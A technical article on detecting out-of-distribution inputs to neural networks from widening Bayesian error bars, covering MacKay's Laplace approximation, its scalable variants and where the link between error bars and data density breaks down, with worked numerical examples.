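# Detecting novel inputs to neural networks from widening error bars, and where the method fails

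## The problem of novel inputs and the terms needed to discuss it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets so that the function reproduces a collection of examples. A novel input is one that differs markedly from those examples; much of the current literature calls it an out-of-distribution input. Networks are usually accurate on inputs that resemble their training data but can be badly wrong on novel ones, and the output often looks just as reasonable in both cases. Novelty detection means catching such inputs while a system is running. In one method, which dates from the 1990s, the engineer computes an error bar for each prediction to show its uncertainty, and treats an unusually wide one as a warning that the input is unfamiliar.

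Much of the early interest came from industry, where engineers had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors and tested a method for detecting them on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* shows how the problem arose in a fault monitor for the motors that point a 34-metre antenna in California, part of NASA's Deep Space Network. The monitor sampled motor current, tachometer voltage and other sensors 50 times a second and reduced each four-second window to twelve numbers. From these, a small network estimated the probabilities of four conditions: normal running, a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and a short circuit in an amplifier. In an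 hour-long test, Smyth introduced known faults after 15 and 45 minutes. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before any fault had been introduced, large transients of unknown origin appeared in the sensor data, and the network labelled them as one of the known faults.

It had no label for anything else. The probabilities of the four conditions always sum to one, whatever the window of data contains. Smyth noted that a large antenna has thousands of possible faults, each very unlikely, but that at least one may well occur over a long enough period. The same thing can happen in factories. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery* that a network trained on a few bearing faults will mistake a new kind of fault for a known one or, possibly worse, for the healthy condition.

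### What the network computes

The antenna monitor performs classification: it assigns each input to one of a small set of classes, or gives a probability for each class. In regression the output is a continuous number, such as a temperature or a flow rate. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, writes the regression problem as

target = h(x) + ε

where x is the vector of inputs, h is the unknown function the network should approximate, and ε is random noise with mean zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and the recorded targets as small as possible. Under that criterion the best possible output at x is the average of the targets that occur there.

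The criterion counts errors only at the training points. Between those points the output depends on how smoothly the function varies, and far from them it is whatever the weights happen to give. A trained feed-forward network, in which signals pass in one direction from inputs to outputs, still returns a number for any input of the right length because it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Paven gives the example of a network fitted to data from a straight line, which follows the line closely where the data lie but can depart from it dramatically on either side.

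The data density p(x) measures how thickly the training data are spread around the point x. If n of N training inputs fall in a small box of volume v around x, then p(x) is roughly n/(Nv). The support is the region of input space in which the process that produced the training data can produce inputs. Support is cruder than density because it only divides the space into inside and outside, but this also makes it easier to estimate. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* gives this reason for presenting a method that estimates only a region containing most of the data, rather than the density itself.

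The support is usually much smaller than the box formed by the ranges of the individual sensors. Paven observes that sensor readings depend on one another and that some combinations correspond to states the machine cannot be in. Two readings can each be well within range but form a combination the network has no data for, so a range check on each sensor is useful but will miss such inputs.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and density

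Engineers have long said that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. For a network with one input variable, interpolating means predicting between two training points, and extrapolating means predicting beyond the outermost ones. With several input variables, "between" needs a new definition, and the usual one is "inside the convex hull", the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. In two dimensions, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data.

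The definition breaks down as the number of input dimensions grows. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a 50-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost tenth of the radius holds 99.5 per cent of the volume. A new point from the same source as the training data therefore tends to land outside the training data's hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is roughly eleven trillion for d = 100.

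They found the same pattern in real images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they projected the images at random onto 10 coordinates, 83 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 coordinates the figure was 12 per cent, and with 30 it was zero. Networks still classify these test images very well, so being outside the hull cannot by itself be a sign of trouble.

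*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 activities in a network's last hidden layer to eight numbers or fewer without losing much accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull. But hull membership was a poor guide to whether the network was right, and closeness to the training data was a better one. The two papers therefore agree that hull membership is the wrong measure for a safety check.

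Nabney, Paven and colleagues at Aston University had reached a similar view twenty-five years earlier, while working out how to assess neural networks for Lloyd's Register, the ship classification society. Their paper, *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, calls the usual definitions of interpolation and extrapolation inaccurate and hard to measure in more than one dimension. It defines interpolation regions as those where training data are dense, and extrapolation regions as those where they are sparse. The researchers reason that data constrain the network's behaviour, so where data are sparse the behaviour is unconstrained and therefore unreliable.

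Paven gives a two-point example of why this is better even with a single input variable. Suppose the training inputs are at 5 and 17, and each contributes a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 to the density. The width is Paven's, but the positions are only for illustration. The density is 0.063 at 4, just outside the interval, and 0.018 at 11, in the middle of the gap. The old definition calls 11 interpolation and 4 extrapolation, although the training data support the network's output much better at 4.

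Density is also different from distance to the nearest training point. If we move the two inputs to 8 and 14, their midpoint, 11, is farther from its nearest training point than 6 is (3 units against 2). But the midpoint has the higher density, 0.081 against 0.055, because both training points contribute substantially to it.

The density definition does not specify how low the density must be for an input to count as novel. Paven admits that "degree of interpolation" would be the more honest term, but settles for a threshold chosen by experience. He also supports the definition partly by citing the finding that error bars widen as density falls, so it would be circular to use the definition as independent evidence that error bars work. Estimating the density is a bigger difficulty. If each of ten inputs is divided into ten intervals, the input space has 10^10 boxes, while a typical application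 of the time had fewer than 10,000 training examples. At most one box in a million could contain a data point. Dependence between the inputs eases the problem by making many of the boxes impossible states, but nobody can estimate p(x) in ten dimensions by counting.

### Three causes of a wrong prediction

A prediction can be wrong because the targets are noisy. If the same sensor readings sometimes go with a flow of 40 and sometimes with 44, no network can predict every case exactly, and more data will not help. A prediction can also be wrong because there were too few data to determine the weights. Many settings of the weights then fit the training examples about equally well but give different predictions at the input in question. More data near that input would make those predictions agree. Finally, the model may have the wrong form, so that no setting of the weights, or none that training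 will reach, gives the right function.

An error bar measures the effects of noise and of undetermined weights. In the standard treatment by Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, the two effects are independent and their variances add:

(error bar)² = weight variance + noise variance

The error bar is the standard deviation of the prediction. The weight variance is the part of the prediction's variance due to uncertainty about the weights, and the noise variance is the part due to scatter in the targets. The weight variance is the part that matters for novelty detection, because an error bar may be wide only because the targets are noisy in a region the data cover thoroughly.

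Williams and colleagues mention the wrong-form error in a footnote, as a further component that arises when the network is not the correct model of the data, and set it aside. This error can be large even when the weight variance is small. If we fit a straight line to 10,000 points from a curve, the data will determine the slope and intercept very precisely, so the weight variance within the range of the data will be tiny, but the line still won't match the curve.

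More recent work shows that error missing from the weight variance can appear in the estimated noise variance instead. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, built an artificial regression problem with one input between 0 and 1. The true function oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise (standard deviation 0.04 at x = 0.2), and is smooth on the right, where the noise is large. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of networks started from different random weights, and used the disagreement among the networks as the counterpart of weight variance. The networks failed to follow the oscillations on the left because the regularization that discourages overfitting also smoothed them away. The disagreement should ideally have been large there, but it stayed low because all the networks were wrong in much the same way, and the estimated noise variance rose to absorb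 the error. An engineer reading those figures would have wrongly concluded that the sensors were noisy and that more data would not help.

This error occurs inside the region the training data cover, where held-out test data can at least reveal it. Far from the training data, no such test exists, and the network's predictions depend largely on the form of the model.

### Where a novel input can lie

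Suppose engineers train a network on records from a marine engine that nearly always runs at idle or full load, with an occasional cold start. Cold starts have low density but lie inside the support, because the process that generated the data does produce them. The training set has a few, and longer recording would supply more.

Half load falls in a gap between clusters of data. It is within the range of every sensor and inside the convex hull, so neither a range check nor a hull check would flag it. The gap may be a thin part of the support, if the engine rarely passes through half load, or it may lie outside the support, if the engine never does so under the conditions of recording. The records alone cannot settle which is true without knowledge of the engine and of how the engineers collected the data.

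A broken temperature sensor, or a fuel the engine has never burned, may put the input outside the support. Recording more data under the old conditions would never produce a similar example, and the output for such an input depends entirely on the network's built-in assumptions.

Safety engineers make similar distinctions but use a different outer boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers claim the system is safe. Its example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but appears in few training images. If the network failed to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training, the fault is in the model, and the sign need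 not be novel. The domain can also differ from the support. If the domain includes snow but the developers gathered all their images in summer, the designers have claimed the system is safe on snowy roads, even though the data process could not produce images of them.

Novel inputs often arrive because conditions drift after deployment. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, loosening sensor mounts, software that mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit, and heavier rain or fog than planned. In the cases they call covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation between inputs and targets stays the same. Wear can instead change that relation. A worn engine may give familiar readings for which the right answer is now different, and a check that uses only the input will not detect this.

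### The task

A novelty check needs a novelty score, a number computed for each input; a threshold above which the system treats the input as novel; and a fallback, which is what the system does instead of using the network's output. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a medical imaging system that does not classify an image if the largest class probability falls below a chosen value, and passes it to a human expert instead. That score is good at finding images on which the known classes overlap. It might have missed the antenna's transients, because a network can give a high probability to the wrong known fault.

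Moving the threshold to miss fewer novel inputs causes more false alarms, and the right balance depends on the fallback. Calling an operator to look at an antenna takes a few minutes. Handing an engine to a simpler controller may reduce efficiency but is tolerable many times a day. Some systems have no safe fallback, so a warning is of little use to them.

An engineer can compute a novelty score either from the network's own error bars, treating unusual width as a sign of novelty, or by comparing the input directly with the training data, without using the network.

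## Computing error bars with a Taylor expansion

David MacKay worked out the standard way to compute a network's error bars while he was a doctoral student at Caltech. He described it in his thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), and in a 1992 journal article, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. Buntine and Weigend also derived approximate error bars for network predictions in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay credits a 1991 paper by Denker and Le Cun alongside his own work.

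The method uses a Taylor expansion twice. A Taylor expansion approximates a complicated function near a chosen point with a simple polynomial that has the same value and slope there and, if needed, the same curvature. The first expansion gives a probability distribution for the weights, and the second converts that distribution into one for the network's output.

### From the training data to the weights

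Training looks for the weights that minimize an objective. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, writes it as

E(w) = (β/2) Σₙ (y(xₙ; w) − tₙ)² + (α/2) Σᵢ wᵢ²

where y(xₙ; w) is the network's output for training input xₙ when its weights are w, and tₙ is the recorded target. The first sum penalizes misfit. The second, known as weight decay, penalizes large weights.

The noise variance is 1/β. Before seeing any data, we assign each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α. This distribution is the prior, and α is its precision. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data, which is proportional to exp(−E(w)). The most probable weights are therefore those that fit the data well and are not too large.

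The posterior of a real network has no usable formula. MacKay's solution was to expand its logarithm to second order around the trained weights w*:

E(w) ≈ E(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ A (w − w*)

The matrix A is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of E with respect to the weights. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so this step, called the Laplace approximation, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on w* with covariance A⁻¹. The variance is small in directions where E rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights tightly there, and large in directions where E is nearly flat.

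Bishop cites a 1969 theorem that posteriors approach a Gaussian as the amount of data grows, but he admits that he uses a Gaussian mainly to simplify the analysis. A network's objective usually has many minima, and the Gaussian describes only the region around one of them.

### From the weights to the output

The other expansion is of the network's output, to first order in the weights:

y(x; w) ≈ y(x; w*) + g(x)ᵀ (w − w*)

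Here g(x) is the output gradient, the vector of derivatives of the output at x with respect to each weight. Ordinary backpropagation computes it in one backward pass. A linear function of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so the uncertainty in the weights gives the output a variance of g(x)ᵀA⁻¹g(x). Adding the noise gives

(error bar)² = 1/β + g(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ g(x)

The first term is the noise variance and the second is the weight variance. When A is diagonal, the weight variance is the sum of gᵢ(x)²/Aᵢᵢ over the weights, where each term is a weight's variance multiplied by the squared sensitivity of the output to that weight. The error bar at x is wide if the output there depends strongly on weights that the data left uncertain.

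An engineer could skip the second expansion by drawing random weights from the Gaussian and running the actual network with each draw. This usually works worse than the linear expansion, although it seems more faithful. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a small tanh network trained on noisy samples of a sine wave. The predictions were scored by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted distributions fit the observed targets better. With the full curvature matrix and both constants tuned to this score, the linear expansion scored 0.51 and sampling scored 3.44.

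The likely reason is that the Gaussian spreads into regions of weight space where the true objective is much higher than its quadratic approximation, so many of the sampled networks do not fit the data. The linear expansion avoids this because its predictions stay centred on the trained network's. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, saw the same effect on a wavy test curve with 1,000 training points, where sampling degraded the average prediction and the linear expansion restored it.

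### A worked example

Consider the model y = w₁ + w₂ tanh(x). It is linear in its weights, so both expansions are exact, and g(x) = (1, tanh x) for any weights. The training inputs are −1, 0 and 1. The prior precision is α = 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, which makes β = 100.

For a model of this kind the Hessian is

A = αI + β Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The first diagonal entry is 1 + 100 × 3 = 301. Since tanh²(1) = 0.580, the second is 1 + 100 × (0.580 + 0 + 0.580) = 117.0. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the contributions from −1 and 1 cancel. So A = diag(301, 117.0).

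At x = 0 the output gradient is (1, 0). The weight variance is 1/301 = 0.0033, the total variance is 0.0133, and the error bar is 0.115. At x = 1 the weight variance is 1/301 + 0.580/117.0 = 0.0083, the total is 0.0183, and the error bar is 0.135.

Before any data arrive, A is αI, and the weight variance is its prior value, 1 + tanh²(x). This equals 1 at x = 0 and 1.58 at x = 1, so three data points have reduced the variance by factors of about 300 and 190, respectively.

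This calculation does not use the targets. Williams and colleagues point out that in models linear in the weights, the error bars do not depend on the targets. We would get 0.115 and 0.135 however poorly a tanh curve fit the three targets, unless we used the misfit to revise β. In a real network, the targets have some influence on the error bars through the trained weights.

Even constant noise can mask a change in the weight variance. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the square root of the weight variance rises by 58 per cent, from 0.058 to 0.091, but the total error bar rises by only 17 per cent.

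### The least-squares version

Statisticians had a similar formula for nonlinear regression that needs no prior. Rivals and Personnaz, in *Construction of Confidence Intervals for Neural Networks Based on Least Squares Estimation*, applied it to networks trained on squared error alone, without weight decay. They stack the output gradients at the N training inputs as the rows of a matrix Z and estimate the weight variance as

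s² g(x)ᵀ (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ g(x)

where s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by N − q, and q is the number of weights. This is the Bayesian weight variance with α set to zero and the Hessian in the simplified form used in the example. The confidence interval is the network's output plus or minus t times the square root of this variance, with t taken from Student's distribution for N − q degrees of freedom.

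The interpretation is different because the least-squares account treats the true weights as fixed and the data as random. If we repeated the experiment many times with fresh noise, about 95 per cent of the 95 per cent intervals would contain the true function value at x. The Bayesian error bar describes how uncertain the weights are given the one data set we have. The least-squares interval is for the underlying function, so an engineer who wants a range for the next measurement has to add the noise variance.

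For the tanh model, the two methods give almost the same standard deviations, 0.058 at x = 0 and 0.091 at x = 1. But three points and two weights leave one degree of freedom, for which t is 12.7 instead of 1.96. If s were exactly 0.1, the half-width of the interval at x = 0 would be 0.73. It would be 0.11 if the noise level were known in advance, and the Bayesian calculation looked precise because we supplied that level.

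Without a prior, the formula gives no answer if the data leave some combination of weights undetermined, because ZᵀZ then has no inverse. Rivals and Personnaz therefore compute the condition number of Z, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and reject networks for which it is much larger than 10⁸. A typical cause is a tanh unit that outputs +1 or −1 on every training input, so that it duplicates the constant term and its incoming weights have no effect. Weight decay would hide the problem, since adding αI makes the matrix invertible again.

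They also tested the formula's accuracy by simulation. For a network with seven weights and 50 training points, they retrained it on 10,000 data sets with fresh noise and measured how much the output varied. The formula's estimate was close to the measured variation. With two inputs and 100 points, the estimate was satisfactory except near one corner where the data were sparser and the function was steep, which is the kind of region where a novelty check has to work.

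Those simulations assumed that the network could represent the true function. When Rivals and Personnaz fitted only 30 points from a more complicated curve, their selection procedure chose a network that was too small. The formula still gave the variance of that network's output correctly, but the output did not match the true curve well, so the intervals were less accurate.

The same paper has an industrial example with 69 measurements of a material's elasticity. In a large region with very few measurements, the estimated standard deviation was surprisingly small. The network's output was nearly flat there and depended little on most of the weights, so g(x) was small. Sparse data widen the error bar at x only if the output there is sensitive to the weights that the missing data would have determined.

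### Full Hessian or Gauss-Newton form

For a general network trained on squared error, the Hessian has an extra term:

A = αI + β Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ + β Σₙ rₙ ∇²y(xₙ)

where rₙ is the residual y(xₙ; w*) − tₙ and ∇²y is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The Gauss-Newton form drops this last term. It needs only first derivatives and is much cheaper.

The term can be dropped because the error bar already relies on a linear expansion of the output. The second derivatives of a linear function are zero, so the Gauss-Newton form is exact for the linearized network. A weaker argument is that the term vanishes when the residuals are small. Edeling and Coveney find this unsatisfying, since residuals of zero would suggest that the network had fitted the noise.

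The Gauss-Newton form also has a practical advantage, because it is always positive definite when α is positive. A covariance matrix must be positive definite, meaning that it gives a positive variance in every direction, and the full Hessian may not be if training stops short of a minimum. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) reports that in a network of 1,932 weights, many diagonal entries of the Hessian were negative, which forces the engineer to overwrite them with arbitrary positive values. According to *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), the Hessians of deep networks generally have this problem.

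The Gauss-Newton form is the sensible default, and little seems to be lost by using it in small cases. Rivals and Personnaz compared the two forms on a simulated single tanh unit and found similar variances, with the Gauss-Newton curve slightly closer in shape to the true one.

### Setting the prior precision and the noise level

MacKay sets α and β by maximizing the evidence, which is the probability of the observed targets after averaging over all settings of the weights. Under the Laplace approximation this leads to two update rules:

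α = γ / Σᵢ wᵢ²

1/β = Σₙ rₙ² / (N − γ)

The quantity γ is the effective number of weights that the data determine. It is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the eigenvalues λ of the data's part of the Hessian. A term is close to 1 if the data determine the corresponding direction, and close to 0 if only the prior determines it. In the tanh example the eigenvalues are 300 and 116.0, so γ is 1.99 out of a possible 2. In practice the engineer alternates between training the weights and updating the two constants.

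The noise estimate is the least-squares estimate with γ in place of q. Subtracting γ from N matters because a flexible network fits some of the noise, which makes its residuals too small. In a test on concrete strength, Edeling and Coveney divide by N alone. This probably underestimates the noise, since their network had about a million weights and learned from some 930 measurements.

MacKay argues that the evidence has three advantages over cross-validation: it is not noisy, it can be optimized during training, and its gradient makes it possible to set many constants at once. The last advantage matters because, in his experiments, the evidence predicted test error well when different groups of weights had their own α, and much less well when all weights shared one.

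Wolpert objected that the averages over α and β have an exact closed form for neural networks, so there is no need to approximate them. According to Bishop, MacKay replied that exact averaging requires other approximations later in the calculation, which can do more harm. In very large networks, Edeling and Coveney found that maximizing the evidence over all the weights pushed the prior variance far too high, because the data left so many directions undetermined. They therefore used only the directions that the data had determined best.

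One can also choose the constants that give the best score on held-out data. Weber and colleagues say this often gives better predictions but takes more computation, because each trial setting requires new error bars.

However, held-out data from familiar conditions are a weak guide to α. Reducing α from 1 to 0.01 in the tanh example makes the prior variance a hundred times larger, but moves the error bar at x = 1 only from 0.1352 to 0.1354. Setting α from the evidence relies on the sizes of the weights the data determined, and on the assumption that the other weights are of similar size. Either way, α has its greatest influence where there are no data to check it, so anyone building a safety check should state and justify its value.

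Williams and colleagues argue that giving every weight the same independent variance is not very sensible in general, because the implied uncertainty about the function changes with the choice of features. In the tanh example, this prior makes the function's prior variance 58 per cent larger at x = 1 than at x = 0, though nothing we know about the problem supports that. They recommend first deciding how uncertain the function should be and how strongly its values at different inputs should be related, then choosing a weight prior that approximates this.

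### Constant or input-dependent noise

So far β has been the same everywhere, but Williams and colleagues describe a case where this assumption gives misleading error bars. Suppose nearly all the data lie in one region, where the noise is low, and a single point lies far away. The dense region dominates the noise estimate, so the estimate is low. Near the isolated point the weight variance falls below the noise variance, so the total variance is less than twice that low estimate. The error bars there are then very narrow, even though they rest on one measurement and there is no evidence about how noisy the targets are near it.

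In *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, Bishop and Qazaz add another model that predicts β(x) from the input. The Hessian becomes αI + Σₙ β(xₙ) g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ, so noisy points contribute less to it, and the noise term in the error bar becomes 1/β(x).

Fitting both models by maximum likelihood, which looks only for the best fit, is risky because the estimated noise can go to zero where the curve passes exactly through a data point. Bishop and Qazaz avoid this by averaging over the curve's weights when they fit the noise. They tested both methods on 100 data sets of ten points each, with noise that grew away from the centre. Their method had an average log-likelihood of −1.38 per test point. Maximum likelihood had an average of −17.1, even after they left out its worst failures.

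Fitting the noise model requires a nested optimization, because the curve has to be refitted for every setting tried. The noise model is also trained, so its predictions are no more reliable on a novel input than those of any other trained model.

### Why large networks need shortcuts

Let p be the number of weights and N the number of training examples. In the Gauss-Newton form, building A takes about Np² operations, inverting it takes about p³, and storing it takes p² numbers. For 1,900 weights and 1,500 training examples, this is about 12 billion operations and 29 megabytes, which a laptop can easily handle. Computing the full Hessian by the automatic differentiation described in *DMA* takes far more operations. Their number grows as p³N, which is about 10¹³ for the same network.

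*Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (Raha, Khare and Patra, 2026) uses two larger networks. One has 98,801 weights and predicts a song's release year from audio features. The other has 1,730,129 weights and sorts small images into two groups. At eight bytes per number, their Hessians would take up 78 gigabytes and 24 terabytes. If there are fewer training examples than weights, a standard matrix identity gives the same answer by inverting an N × N matrix instead of a p × p one, but for large data sets that matrix is also too large.

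### Using only the last layer

The simplest shortcut is to freeze every layer except the last. The model is then linear in its remaining weights, like the tanh example, except that the features are the activities of the last hidden layer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls last-layer versions the most practical form of the Laplace approximation. In the two networks studied by Raha and colleagues, the last layer has 201 and 65 weights, so inverting the Hessian takes at most a few million operations. Computing g(x) doesn't require backpropagation, because g(x) is the list of hidden activities plus a constant.

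This leaves out all uncertainty about the features. If the hidden layers turn a novel input into the same activities as a familiar one, the two inputs will have identical error bars.

Engineers often adapt large language models with LoRA, which freezes each original m × n weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, m × r and r × n. This leaves r(m + n) weights to train. For m = n = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. A related shortcut is to apply the Laplace approximation to these added weights alone. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives the storage as proportional to r(m + n), plus some overhead. This method assumes the original weights are known exactly, so the error bars reflect only the uncertainty that remains in the added weights after training on the adaptation data.

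### Using a subset of the weights

The engineer can keep any k weights, rather than a whole layer, and treat the rest as fixed. Raha and colleagues prove that every such choice, including the last layer, underestimates the weight variance of the full calculation on average, and that adding weights to the subset never makes the underestimate worse. With α and β held fixed, the same inequality holds at each individual input. Intuitively, fixing a weight amounts to claiming that we know it exactly. If we keep only the weight on tanh(x) in our example, the error bar drops from 0.115 to 0.100 at x = 0 and from 0.135 to 0.122 at x = 1.

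An earlier method keeps the weights with the largest estimated individual variances. The output tends to be least sensitive to those weights, so they contribute little to the error bar on ordinary inputs. Raha and colleagues instead keep the weights with the largest average squared gradient over a reference data set. They prove that, under certain symmetry assumptions, this choice becomes the best possible subset of its size as the data grow, and the earlier method's choice becomes the worst. Their method takes roughly one pass over the reference data plus Nk² operations. A refined version also accounts for correlations between weights, which takes an extra k³ operations.

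In the experiments, the new methods came much closer to the full error bars than the earlier method did, and they matched or beat the last layer at similar subset sizes. But the test inputs resembled the training data. If a weight has small gradients on familiar inputs, the data hardly determined it, so its variance stays near the prior value of 1/α. When a novel input makes the output sensitive to that weight, the full formula gives a wide error bar, but a subset chosen by gradient size omits the weight and so misses the widening. The experiments therefore do not show which subset is best for novelty detection.

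### Ignoring correlations between weights

Keeping only the diagonal of A reduces storage to p numbers and makes the inverse trivial to compute. This changes nothing in the tanh example, because A was already diagonal, but it makes a large difference if we move the training inputs to 0, 1 and 2. The full calculation then gives a weight variance of 0.0095 at the edge of the data (x = 0) and 0.0040 in the middle (x = 1). The diagonal version gives 0.0033 and 0.0071, so a novelty check based on it would rank the middle of the data as less familiar than the edge.

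As a compromise, Kronecker-factored approximations describe each layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs needs 80,000 numbers instead of 1.6 billion. The approximation keeps some of the correlations within a layer but, in the usual version, drops those between layers.

Some researchers think it hardly matters whether one uses the full matrix, its diagonal or only the last layer. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which diagonal and last-layer versions often predicted at least as well as fuller ones. In Weber and colleagues' results, the ranking depends on how they tuned the constants α and β. When they tuned both together to the negative log-likelihood, the last layer scored 0.45, the full matrix 0.51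 and the diagonal 2.58 (lower is better). When they tuned only α, using the evidence, the diagonal scored best at 0.77 and the last layer worst at 1.53.

Scores like these are a poor basis for choosing a novelty check. Noise usually accounts for most of the error bar on familiar inputs, and retuning α can compensate for an approximation that is too narrow or too wide overall. Neither corrects an approximation that ranks inputs in the wrong order.

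### Low-rank versions

A low-rank version finds the few directions in weight space in which the data's part of the Hessian is largest. The Lanczos algorithm can do this without storing the matrix, because it only needs to multiply the matrix by a vector repeatedly. Each multiplication takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per training example. Edeling and Coveney run ten more iterations than the number of directions they want to keep.

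What happens to the other directions matters more than the algorithm. Edeling and Coveney give them zero variance. Weber and colleagues leave them at their prior variance. In the tanh example the steepest direction is the constant term, and keeping only that direction gives the following error bars:

| Calculation | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| Steepest direction, zero variance for the other | 0.115 | 0.115 |
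| Steepest direction, prior variance for the other | 0.115 | 0.770 |

The approximation keeps the directions that the data determined best and discards the uncertain ones. Giving the discarded directions zero variance therefore makes the error bars too narrow, while giving them their prior variance makes the error bars too wide, because it ignores the information the data provide about them. For a safety check, error bars that are too wide are usually preferable, though they can cause many false alarms if too few directions are kept.

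In the concrete-strength test, Edeling and Coveney kept 50 directions out of about a million, and their 90 per cent intervals contained only about 60 per cent of the held-out measurements. Discarding the other directions may explain only part of the shortfall, because they built the intervals from the spread of the network's outputs without adding the noise variance.

To fix this, they divide the data term in the objective by N, which treats the whole data set as one average observation. Three directions were then enough to reach 90 per cent. But in their test on the wavy curve, the intervals barely changed when they increased the training set from 50 points to 1,000. The weight variance should shrink as data accumulate, and with this scaling it no longer does.

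Engineers can also save time by estimating the steepest directions from a sample of the data. For a molecule-generating network with 1.6 million weights, Edeling and Coveney used 93,000 of the 58.7 million records. Most of their trial runs agreed closely on the steepest direction. One run, which used a larger sample than they finally chose, gave a direction almost unrelated to the others, probably because the Lanczos algorithm had not converged. They suggest repeating the calculation on several random samples and comparing the directions, which would expose such a failure.

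## What the error bars say about data density

Bishop conjectured in 1994 that the weight variance, g(x)ᵀA⁻¹g(x), is roughly inversely proportional to the data density p(x). This relationship is not obvious from the formula, which does not contain p(x). In 1995 Williams and colleagues worked out when the conjecture is true. Most of their analysis concerns models of the form y = Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ(x), where training adjusts the weights wⱼ but not the basis functions φⱼ. The tanh example is such a model, with basis functions 1 and tanh(x).

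### The effect of one training point

Before any data arrive, the prior on the weights implies a covariance between the function's values at any two inputs x and x′. We can write it as C(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′)/α, and C(x, x) is then the prior variance at x. A single training point at x₁ changes the weight variance at x to

C(x, x) − C(x, x₁)² / (σ² + C(x₁, x₁))

where σ² is the noise variance, 1/β. At x₁ itself this simplifies to

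σ² r / (1 + r)

where r is the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance at x₁. Since r/(1 + r) is always less than 1, the weight variance at a training point is always below the noise variance. If the tanh example had only one training point, at x = 0, then r would be 100 and the weight variance there would fall from 1 to 0.0099. The total error bar would fall from 1.005 to 0.141.

How far this reduction extends depends on the prior covariance, and there is no reduction where the covariance is zero. When the noise is small, the training point reduces the prior variance at x by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the function's values at x and x₁. If the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale, the point removes 37 per cent of the prior variance at distance ℓ and only 2 per cent at distance 2ℓ.

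However, the covariance can level off with distance instead of falling, as in the tanh example, where it is 1 + tanh(x) tanh(x′). A single training point at x = 1 reduces the weight variance at x = 5 from 2.00 to 0.048. At x = −1, which is half as far from the training point, it reduces the variance from 1.58 to 1.47. Under a novelty check based on this model, x = 5 would count as far more familiar than x = −1.

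D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that this conflict between good prediction and novelty detection is sometimes unavoidable. They fitted data from a periodic function with two priors. Under the first, the correlation between function values fell with distance, and the error bars widened away from the data. The second assumed a periodic function and had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but its error bars no longer reflected where the data lay, because a measurement in one cycle of a repeating function also tells us about the others.

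Williams and colleagues also prove that adding a training point to a model of this kind never raises the weight variance at any input. The variance curve for any single training point is therefore an upper bound on the curve for the whole training set. Qazaz, Williams and Bishop study this bound in another paper, *An Upper Bound on the Bayesian Error Bars for Generalized Linear Regression* (1997).

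The proof assumes that the noise level, the prior precision and the basis functions stay the same. Retraining a network on more data usually changes all of them, so its weight variance can rise at some inputs. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured a related quantity, how much the predictions of image classifiers varied when random units were switched off. This variation usually fell as the training set grew, but it rose in some networks trained with a method that favours flat minima of the objective.

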